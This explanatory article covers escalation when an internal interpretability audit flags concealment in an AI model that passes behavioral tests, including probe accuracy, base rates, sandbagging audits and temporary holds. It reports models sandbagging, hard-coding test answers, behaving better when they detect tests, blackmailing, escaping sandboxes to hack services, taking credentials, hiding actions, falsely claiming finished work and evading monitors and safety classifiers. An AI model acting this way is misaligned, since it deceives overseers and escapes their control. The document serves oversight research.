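# Escalation when an internal audit flags an AI model that passes its behavioral tests

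## What is an internal alarm, and how can a model that trips one still pass its behavioral tests?

Developers check large AI models for safety in two main ways. Behavioral testing judges a model by what it writes and does in response to chosen inputs. A white-box audit also examines the model's internal activations or weights. Sometimes a reading taken inside the model points to deception, concealment or another problem that the behavioral tests do not show. Escalation is the process that follows such a reading. People check the reading, try to make the problem appear in the model's behavior, decide whether to restrict or delay the model in the meantime, and record their decision and reasons.

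Auditors examine a model's internals because its outputs alone cannot settle some questions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test whether audits find it. Both models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. Once the researchers removed the written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told the lie from the honest answer. The researchers looked for the difference in the models' activations.

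### How auditors read a model's internals

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It processes each token through many layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The activations encode what the model has computed so far about the text and what should come next. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space, so the activations lie further along a concept's direction when that concept is present.

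A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as deception, in a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant: score = *w* · *h* + *b*. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) uses a typical method. It collects activations from statements of fact in truthful and deceptive examples, fits a classifier at each layer to separate the two groups, and keeps the layer that separates them best on another set of examples. The probe then scores every token in a new response, and the average is the response's score. If a model instructed to lie writes that Paris is in Italy, a working probe should score that sentence higher than an honest sentence about Paris.

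Researchers choose a probe's concept in advance, but they interpret a sparse autoencoder's directions only after it has learned them. The autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where nearly all the coefficients *f* are zero at any one token. Each direction *d* is a feature, meaning a direction in a model's activations that tends to be active when a particular concept is present. Researchers, or another AI model, read the passages on which a feature is most active and name it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature that responds to phrases like "jackpot" and that grew more active as the model made headway during a coding session. A feature's name is a summary of examples, and it can be too broad or wrong.

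An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, though its descriptions are sometimes inaccurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of these tools, including activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders. In a natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model turns an activation into a description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and was about to complete the couplet. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model already planned to end on "rabbit".

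Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations to see how its behavior changes: *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. Unlike the other tools, which only read the model's internal states, steering changes them, so it can test whether a state influences what the model does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested steering on the same couplet. They edited the verbalizer's description so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "carrots" became "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference as their direction. When they added it at the end of the first line, the rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

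### What counts as an alarm, and what counts as clean

An internal alarm is a white-box reading that passes a set threshold or that an auditor judges to be a sign of a problem. Probes and features produce numbers, so they need thresholds. When Anthropic monitored the training of Mythos Preview, it flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a collection of transcripts used to establish what readings are normal. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in AI agents that use tools, trained separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. It set their thresholds to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns in one setting and 1% in a stricter one. Thresholds like these let some alarms fire when nothing is wrong. With a 99th-percentile threshold, about one transcript in a hundred will trip a given feature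 if new transcripts resemble the calibration set.

A verbalizer produces sentences, and a person usually has to decide whether a phrase in them, such as "inventing a narrative", is a sign of trouble.

A model is behaviorally clean if its behavioral tests have not shown the flagged problem, though the problem may still be present. The term always refers to one problem and one set of tests, so a model can be behaviorally clean for concealment and still do badly on flattery.

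Alarms also differ in scope. An alarm may indicate only that the activations matched a pattern at certain tokens in one transcript, or it may concern a standing tendency of the model, including on inputs that nobody has tried. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why it is hard to infer a tendency from a single transcript. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see whether the dog persists when the owner is plainly skeptical. Similarly, if a model has been trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, its answers look deceptive but may be a reflex, and a single transcript cannot show which.

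A reading that recurs on unrelated inputs is better evidence of a tendency than a reading on a single input. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news account of an Anthropic study, describes a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. Its internal representations of "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active even on ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a related distinction between pervasive misalignment and misalignment that depends on context. It argues that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist, but it argues only that the expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment is low.

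### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and staff are already using the release candidate to review code. Auditors run a set of features over 1,000 of the review transcripts, and a feature labeled "concealment" passes its threshold in 30 of them. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the calibration set, so about 10 would be expected from ordinary text. The reviews read well, and none mentions hiding anything. Behavioral testers have run 4,000 sessions, many with flaws planted in the code to see whether the model would keep quiet about them, and have found nothing wrong.

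If the transcripts are independent of one another, thirty readings where ten were expected are unlikely to be chance. Something about code review affects this feature, though that may not be a problem. The hypothetical auditors have more than an isolated reading, but they haven't shown a general tendency because every alarm comes from one kind of task.

### Five explanations of the mismatch

At least five explanations fit the hypothetical record, and more than one may be true at once. They require different follow-up work, so running another 4,000 sessions of the same sort may settle very little.

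The detector may be wrong. The "concealment" feature might respond to a stylistic quirk of code review that has nothing to do with hiding. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception probes can rely on spurious correlations and fire on responses that are not deceptive. Verbalizers also sometimes invent details. Auditors can test the detector by running it on matched text known to be honest and by checking whether a tool built on a different principle gives the same reading.

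The detector may also have correctly identified a concept that is harmless in context. Code under review is full of hidden passwords, masked fields and obfuscated functions, and a model that reads about concealment will represent concealment. Anthropic discarded groups of flagged transcripts in which the model was merely reading about a concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Role-play is less clear-cut, though Smith and colleagues doubt that a model instructed to play a deceptive character counts as strategically deceptive. To check for a harmless cause, the hypothetical auditors can read the flagged passages and then vary the subject matter. If the feature stops activating when they remove the password handling from the code, it was probably responding to the subject matter. Searching the transcript for suspicious words is not enough, since secrecy-related features in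 Mythos Preview once activated on text that did not refer to concealment.

A third possibility is that the tests missed the inputs that set the problem off. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter. Such tests are unreliable at finding backdoors, where a model misbehaves only on a particular trigger. Tests can also miss a fault that has no trigger but is rare. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each session, the chance that *n* sessions show nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions, 4,000 hypothetical test sessions would show nothing about 67% of the time, yet a million sessions of real use would contain roughly a hundred instances. Even if the tests resembled real use perfectly, 4,000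 sessions without a fault would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,300. If this is the explanation, the next step is a better search, guided by the flagged passages, for realistic inputs on which the flagged problem appears in behavior.

Better inputs will not help if the model can tell that they are tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test, and it weakens the evidence when the model's behavior changes with it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task built around a tempting shortcut, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The result comes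 from one environment and a few days' work. Still, if the hypothetical candidate recognizes planted flaws as planted, its 4,000 clean sessions show only how it behaves under observation. The developer would need either to use tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work or to suppress the recognition by steering and test again. In the study that The Insider covered, researchers switched off the internal patterns for "fake" and "invented" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a staged scenario, and the model resorted to blackmail in some runs, which it had never done in that scenario before.

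Finally, the flaw may be real but have no effect on what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the white-box scoring scale for Claude Mythos 5.2, which allows for this. Scores of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence and states that are present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher requires a link to a concrete choice or action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example of an internal state without bad conduct, in which the model treats a situation as a test, never says so, and behaves well anyway. Auditors can check for this with steering. If strengthening or weakening the "concealment" direction leaves the hypothetical model's reviews unchanged, the state probably has no effect on that task. It may still affect other work, or start to matter after further training,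 so this explanation also calls for continued monitoring.

### When an alarm can fire

The same reading means different things at different points in a model's life. During training, the model is still changing and the developer can often repair the cause. Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from the later part of Mythos Preview's training and sometimes fixed problems the features revealed, but it never used the feature readings as a direct training signal. That restraint is sensible because a model trained not to trigger a detector may learn to evade it and keep the flaw.

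Internal use exposes only the developer's own systems and staff, but that exposure can be serious when the model works as an agent with access to company infrastructure. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use in February 2026. This was the first time it had held such a review before internal use.

The alarm in the hypothetical case comes later, before release, when staff already rely on the model but customers do not yet have it. In its white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took all the activations from an early snapshot of the model, and readings from a snapshot may no longer hold for the version that ships. If an old version trips an alarm, auditors therefore need to repeat the measurement on the release candidate before they can say which version has the problem.

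After release, auditors can take readings from real use, which removes much of the worry about artificial tests, but the compute each tool needs limits which ones they can use. A verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript, though it has run one on conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. Probes need far less compute, and Hollinsworth and colleagues mention production systems that already use them. If an alarm goes off at this stage, people are using the model while auditors investigate.

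## How likely is it that the alarm is right?

In the hypothetical case, a "concealment" feature exceeded its threshold in 30 of 1,000 code reviews, while 4,000 test sessions found nothing. The chance that the model really conceals problems depends on how common this flaw is among comparable models, how often the detector fires on flawed and on sound models, and how often the tests would expose the flaw if it were there. Nobody knows these rates for the hypothetical model, but published studies give a rough idea of plausible values, and trying those values shows which rates matter most.

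### The base-rate calculation

The numbers here are all illustrative. Suppose 100 of 10,000 release candidates have the flaw, and the audit readings as a whole lead the auditors to suspect 90% of the flawed models and 5% of the sound ones. That produces 90 alarms on the 100 flawed models and 495 on the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, so an alarm means about a 15% chance of a flaw. Most alarms are false, even with a fairly good detector, because sound models outnumber flawed ones 99 to 1.

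Now suppose the behavioral tests would catch 80% of flawed models and never flag a sound one. If they find nothing, 18 flawed models remain among the 513 that tripped the alarm and passed, and the chance of a flaw falls to about 3.5%. If the tests would catch only 20%, 72 flawed models remain among 567, and the chance stays near 13%. The general rule multiplies odds:

odds after = odds before × (detector's hit rate ÷ its false-alarm rate) × (share of flawed models that pass the tests ÷ share of sound models that pass)

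With the stronger tests this gives (1/99) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.20/1) ≈ 0.036, which is the 3.5% chance again. Other base rates give these illustrative results:

| Share of models with the flaw | After the alarm | After clean tests that catch 20% | After clean tests that catch 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 13% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 62% | 29% |

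The base rate matters a great deal and is the hardest number to estimate. A developer has only a few earlier models to look back on, and its tests may have missed flaws in those too.

The multiplication also assumes independence. Among flawed models, and separately among sound ones, tripping the detector must not make a model more or less likely to fail the tests. If this assumption is wrong for flawed models, the effect is limited. With an 80% catch rate, only 20 of the 100 flawed models pass the tests. The chance of a flaw is 3.9% if all 20 trip the detector, and 2.0% if only 10 do, which is the minimum possible. If the assumption is wrong for sound models, the answer can change more. Suppose an odd writing style causes half of the 495 false alarms and also makes those models fail the tests. Passing the tests would then rule out that explanation, and the chance of a flaw would be about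 6.8%.

Using a catch rate that does not apply to the flaw in question is worse. Testers may have measured their 80% on flaws that show up readily. If the flawed model recognizes tests and behaves well in them, the true catch rate may be close to zero, and 4,000 clean sessions would leave the chance that the alarm is right at 15%. A second alarm from a different tool with the same error rates would raise that chance to 77% if the two tools erred independently, but it would add nothing if both were reacting to the same turn of phrase.

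### Measured accuracy

Some of the best published figures come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple contrasts, such as a model instructed to be honest or to lie. They then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, including one in which a model acting as a trading bot hides insider trading from its manager. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. If those rates held for whole models, and 1 in 100 models had a flaw, a flagged model would have roughly an even chance of being flawed. But the study scored single responses, and ordinary chat is an easy comparison, since a probe that rarely flags it may still flag an honest discussion of fraud.

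The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* shows that a detector can have an excellent overall score and still be a weak alarm. Its AUROC was 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 19% of the runs with falsification. It caught 57% at 2% and all of them at 5%. The test set had only 37 such runs, so each one changes the detection rate by almost three percentage points.

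Those false-alarm rates are also per turn, and the agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 2% rate per turn would affect about 28% of honest runs. The high AUROC suggests that they were concentrated in far fewer runs, but that may not hold for another developer's data. The researchers also replayed the agents' transcripts through a different model and applied the probe to that model's activations, so the probe had no access to what the original agents had computed.

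A probe can fail badly on a kind of lie that is missing from its training data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026) tested a simple probe on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. At the deeper of the two layers they tried, its AUROC was 0.84 when the model lied about itself, for instance by claiming to be human, and 0.56 when it denied knowing the user's gender. It was 0.31 when the model gave a wrong answer to a dangerous question, and 0.13 when it denied having hazardous knowledge. The last two scores are worse than guessing, which means the probe tended to rate those lies as more honest than the truthful answers.

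Probes scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when they were trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about deception. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but the general probe had learned the wrong direction for it. Sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers tried on another model, did no better than raw activations. An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model might lie, so the most useful accuracy figures come from lies that the detector has never seen. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes this way on four open-weight models, holding out whole types of lie from the training data.

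### The sandbagging auditing game

A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for example by underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organized by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms.

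In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged one of the five correctly. It rated all three sound models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, although the scoring rules encouraged extreme estimates. It also said that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, but its deception-probe scores were strongly elevated across many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. This internal alarm was right, but the blue team, which saw the scores, did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

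The team had reason for its doubts. On one sound model, Baobab, the probes fired on double negatives and repeated answer options, with no clean way to correct for this. Another sound model, Maple, scored high against a small set of ordinary conversations, but not against a larger, more varied set that the researchers used later. On Oak, one probe's scores did not rise when the team prompted the model to sandbag, so the team rightly discarded that probe. The behavioral evidence was no more reliable. The team found the behavior of the third sound model, Yew, suspicious, even though Yew was a copy of the blue team's trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing.

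In a second phase, the blue team could now train the models. It trained them on a single correct demonstration of a task and looked for large improvements. This exposed Cedar and led the team to drop its accusation against Maple, but the team also gave up its correct verdict on Oak and finished with two of five verdicts right.

After the game, the researchers examined features in Llama-3.3-70B, the non-sandbagging model from which the red team had built both sandbaggers. Its most active feature on the tests was labeled as relating to refusing unethical requests, even though the model was not openly refusing anything. An auditor could easily have taken that for a sign of sandbagging. The game is too small to yield detection rates, since it had one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round. But it shows that a true alarm and several false ones can look much alike to competent people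 working against a deadline.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as constant flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, in which a second model wrote varied passages for the examined model to continue. That tool was black-box, meaning that it used only the examined model's inputs and outputs.

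White-box tools helped with the easier targets. On models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and had received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Part of the problem was that the investigator did not always interpret the tools' output correctly. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator still asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Steering models toward honesty was harmful because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

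Every model in AuditBench is flawed, so the study can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, but its results roughly indicate how much behavioral testing catches. Using its success rates of 35.5% and 58.0% as the catch rate in the illustrative calculation gives about a 10% and a 7% chance, respectively, that a model with clean tests is flawed. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across the tools was 22%, which would give about a 12% chance. These estimates are loose because naming a hidden behavior in ten guesses differs from seeing it in a test, and because a developer would probably use a stronger investigator than the small model in the study.

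### From planted flaws to natural ones

Nearly all of these figures come from flaws that researchers planted or lies they requested. Detectors may do worse on flaws that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be more diffuse. Detectors may also do better on a model that sandbags for its own reasons, because it might leave more traces. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so those models did not need to reason about it.

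To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception. They instructed Google's Gemini that it was a different model called Qwen, found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this, and concluded that the instruction had changed what the model believed about itself. If they are right, a study that labeled Gemini's answers as lies would wrongly count it as an error when a detector didn't flag them. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in a well-known honesty benchmark. It often guessed an AI safety researcher, which suggests that it recognized the scenes as artificial. Their doubts about role-play also apply to the insider-trading scene in the Apollo study.

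Newer studies deal with parts of this. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to deceive, including some from AuditBench, but none of them was trained to evade the detectors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to natural flaws because it uses models that already withhold information. Asking the model to classify its own response was a strong lie detector in that study, and probes were an alternative that needed less compute. That is encouraging for detecting censorship, but a model that doesn't reveal its lies so readily would be harder to catch.

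### Alarms by chance

The illustrative 5% false-alarm rate is for one detector, and auditors often watch many. The sparse autoencoder in Moustafa and colleagues' study has 131,072 features. An auditor who watches 1,000 features, with each threshold set at the 99th percentile for ordinary transcripts, should expect about ten features to exceed their thresholds on any ordinary transcript. To keep the chance of a false alarm to about 5% per transcript, each feature could exceed its threshold on only 1 ordinary transcript in 20,000. To set thresholds that high, the auditor would need a calibration set of many more than 20,000 transcripts.

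This objection does not undermine the hypothetical 30 readings if the transcripts are independent. A feature that passes its threshold on 1% of ordinary transcripts would pass it on at least 30 of 1,000 less than once in a million tries, so even a search through 100,000 features would rarely produce such a result by luck. A count of 18 would be much weaker evidence, because a single feature would reach it by chance about 1.4% of the time, and among 1,000 features more than a dozen would. However, independence is doubtful in code review. If most of the 30 transcripts came from one project full of masked passwords, they would amount to something closer to one observation than to 30.

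### How much clean behavior proves

Passing behavioral tests makes the alarm less likely to be right only to the extent that the tests catch real problems, and they may be catching fewer. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In one set of tests, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

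The models in the sandbox tests were following instructions, so the result concerns what they can do rather than what they are inclined to do. It is still relevant to the catch rate, because testers have less evidence of why a model behaved well when it works out an answer without writing its reasoning down, and a model that can evade a monitor on request could also do so for other reasons. The institute had raised the broader concern in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade. But according to the institute's December report, other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so the report does not support relying on white-box tools instead.

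A clean record is most informative when the model had no reason to suspect a test, the task gave it a real opportunity to misbehave, and someone checked the result against the facts. In the hypothetical sessions with planted flaws, the model may have had reason to suspect a test.

### Can interpretability be reliable?

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper with Smith, has argued that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to find deception in AI systems far more capable than people. Nanda uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda once thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, could be that reliable, but now doubts this for several reasons. The tools miss things, and there is no ground truth to check their explanations against. Models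 seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner structure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools misread them. Above all, it is very hard to prove that deception is absent, because nobody can say whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

Most of this argument concerns missed flaws, so it is a strong reason not to treat a detector's silence as proof that a model is sound, but a weaker reason to doubt an alarm. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, and values it as a layer of defense whose errors differ from those of behavioral tests. Even if a detector missed half of all flawed models, an alarm from it would raise the probability of a flaw from 1% to about 9%, given the illustrative 5% false-alarm rate. False alarms are the greater threat to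 the hypothetical auditors' reading, and the evidence for them comes from the sandbagging game and the failures of probes on unfamiliar lies.

Some researchers reply that behavioral tests are even more limited, because no study of responses can separate a safe model from a dangerous one if both respond identically to everything the testers try. An imperfect internal signal may then be the only evidence available. Others add that developers put heavy training pressure on a model's outputs and much less on its activations, so the activations may be more faithful. This advantage is lost if developers train models against their detectors. Nanda also thinks some behavioral methods could work despite the training pressure, such as editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded it is not being tested.

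The Apollo figures came up in the same debate as a sign that probes were already close to reliable. Nanda replied that it would be shocking if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. The later results from Moustafa and colleagues support this, since their probe went from useful to worse than guessing when the kind of lie changed.

Another objection is that internal evidence may be correct and still convince no one. That happened with Cedar, where the people who had built the probes set the scores aside.

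## What should be restricted and checked first?

On the illustrative figures, the hypothetical model has about a 3.5% to 15% chance of actually concealing problems. Staff are relying on its code reviews, so the developer needs to limit the harm a real flaw could do while auditors check the reading. The first steps are to save the evidence, grade the finding, impose the narrowest adequate hold, and give a named person a deadline. A hold is a temporary block on some or all uses of a model while people investigate a finding.

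Developers have published parts of this process, mostly from cases in which a model's capabilities or visible misconduct prompted them to act. The order of the steps given here, and their application to an alarm from an internal audit, are inferences.

### Save the evidence

The first step is to save the evidence, because a developer that keeps training may soon no longer have the flagged model. Auditors need the exact model snapshot, the full flagged transcripts with their prompts and tool outputs, a sample of unflagged transcripts, and the detector with its threshold and calibration set.

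Activations take up far more space than text. Suppose the hypothetical model has 80 layers of 8,000 numbers each, at two bytes per number, and the 1,000 code-review transcripts average 20,000 tokens. One layer's activations would take up 320 gigabytes, and all 80 layers about 26 terabytes. The auditors could save the activations around the flagged passages and recompute the rest as needed, since the same snapshot produces nearly the same numbers from the same text.

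Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the company logs every transcript from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and most transcripts from evaluations. Staff can therefore investigate later, "absent tampering". Given that caveat, a flagged model with access to company systems should probably have no access to the logs.

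The developer should also put off any repair, since retraining could stop the "concealment" feature from activating without fixing the flaw. Anthropic applies fixes for subtler alignment problems only once it is confident it understands the cause. Its fixes for blackmail by AI agents took several months to develop, and it has deliberately left some behavior, such as whistleblowing, alone because it has not done the same analysis of that behavior.

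### Grade the finding

Anthropic's published triage process is informal. Staff report strange behavior on the company's internal Slack and weigh several factors to decide how much effort to spend on it. They are more likely to assemble a team for a major problem, and less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it works poorly for internal alarms, because nobody knows yet whether there is a path to harm. Anthropic has not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations work, and it says they may miss subtler misalignment when the evidence is ambiguous.

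This is an inference, but a better scheme would grade the finding by the harm that would follow if it were right and by what the model can currently do. For example, a "concealment" reading is less urgent in a model that drafts text for a person to check than in one that can merge code by itself. Access matters even when a model is well aligned. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk, because it was more capable and people gave it more freedom.

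As a rough test, a temporary hold is worth imposing if *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is right, *L* is the loss the hold would prevent if so, and *C* is the loss the hold would cause. At the illustrative 13%, *L* has to be about eight times *C*, and at 3.5% about 29 times. Nobody can measure *L* precisely, but a restriction that causes little loss can be worth imposing even when the alarm is probably false.

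### Choose a hold

A developer can pause some work on its models while other work continues, as OpenAI did after a serious incident in July 2026. Its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI was responding to visible misconduct, and no white-box reading was involved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced the pause in August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

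Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It kept the strictest controls for its Astra models, which it thought might reach a critical level of hacking ability. It also gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to secured environments. That choice is worth copying, because a hold that also stops the investigators will last longer than necessary.

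Several kinds of hold are available after an internal alarm, and a developer can combine them:

| Hold | What it stops | What can continue | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions | Actions such as merging code or using credentials | Work that a person checks | Inference |
| Release | Access for customers | Internal use and testing | Inference |
| Internal access | Use outside a small testing group | Testing | Anthropic, February 2026 |
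| Training | Selected training runs | Smaller runs and evaluations | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Full | Everything except the investigation | Study of the saved snapshot | Inference |

A hold is adequate if it covers the ways the suspected flaw could do serious harm before the deadline. In the hypothetical case, delaying the release isn't enough, because the candidate already reviews the company's own code. The developer could also require a person or a different model to repeat each review before anyone merges the code, and recheck code the candidate has already approved. Anthropic describes a similar check, in which it would search for actions like the one it had caught and reverse their effects.

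These restrictions would let staff keep submitting code to the candidate, which has some value because auditors would still receive transcripts of real work. A full hold would be safer in the short run but would leave auditors with only staged tests.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

The closest published precedent is Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview in February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important, overlooked detail. Anthropic reviewed the model because its capabilities had risen sharply during training and the company worried about what a misaligned model could do inside its systems, not because of an internal alarm. With earlier models, Anthropic had allowed internal use as soon as evaluations during training suggested that a snapshot was ready.

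This time Anthropic kept the first deployable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code and restricted it to a small testing group for 24 hours. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran roughly a dozen checks in parallel. An AI investigator staged conversations to look for misconduct, and the team repeated these conversations with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed. Other checks looked for sandbagging and measured how well the model could evade safeguards or reason without writing anything down. The team also replayed a week of real coding prompts from staff and reviewed the model's recent behavior in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

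The model had refused to help with the thefts, and the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't or submitted proofs it knew to be wrong. The team put these findings into a single recommendation to go ahead, which research leadership reviewed before Anthropic lifted the block. Internal use began on February 24.

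Monitoring of internal use revealed the worst behavior only afterwards. Early versions took credentials from the memory of running programs, and one shut down other people's evaluation jobs despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions.

Anthropic gave several reasons why the review had missed this. Its AI investigator had trouble imitating very long work sessions, a small testing group could not reproduce the variety of real use, and the one-day limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviors were also rare. Later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single model responses). Even at a rate of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 completions that resembled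 real use for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt.

In another exercise, Anthropic trained a model organism to put bugs in code only after it had used the same external memory file across several sessions. The alignment audit missed the flaw, but the company's monitoring detected the harmful behavior. Later, in September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use had also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers in rare cases, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

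Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside real agent tools. The review was a coarse check on acute risks, and it produced a decision on time. The later incidents suggest that a developer should lift a hold in stages, restoring the riskiest permissions last and keeping monitoring in place throughout.

When the deadline passes, the owner should have to decide whether to lift, change or extend the hold, and if the owner decides nothing, the hold should stay. This rule is an inference, as is the idea of naming one person as owner, preferably someone whose own work doesn't depend on the launch date. Whether that person can overrule a product team depends on their formal authority. In the hypothetical case, suppose the lead auditor becomes the owner, with a deadline of five working days.

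### Find the transcripts worth reading

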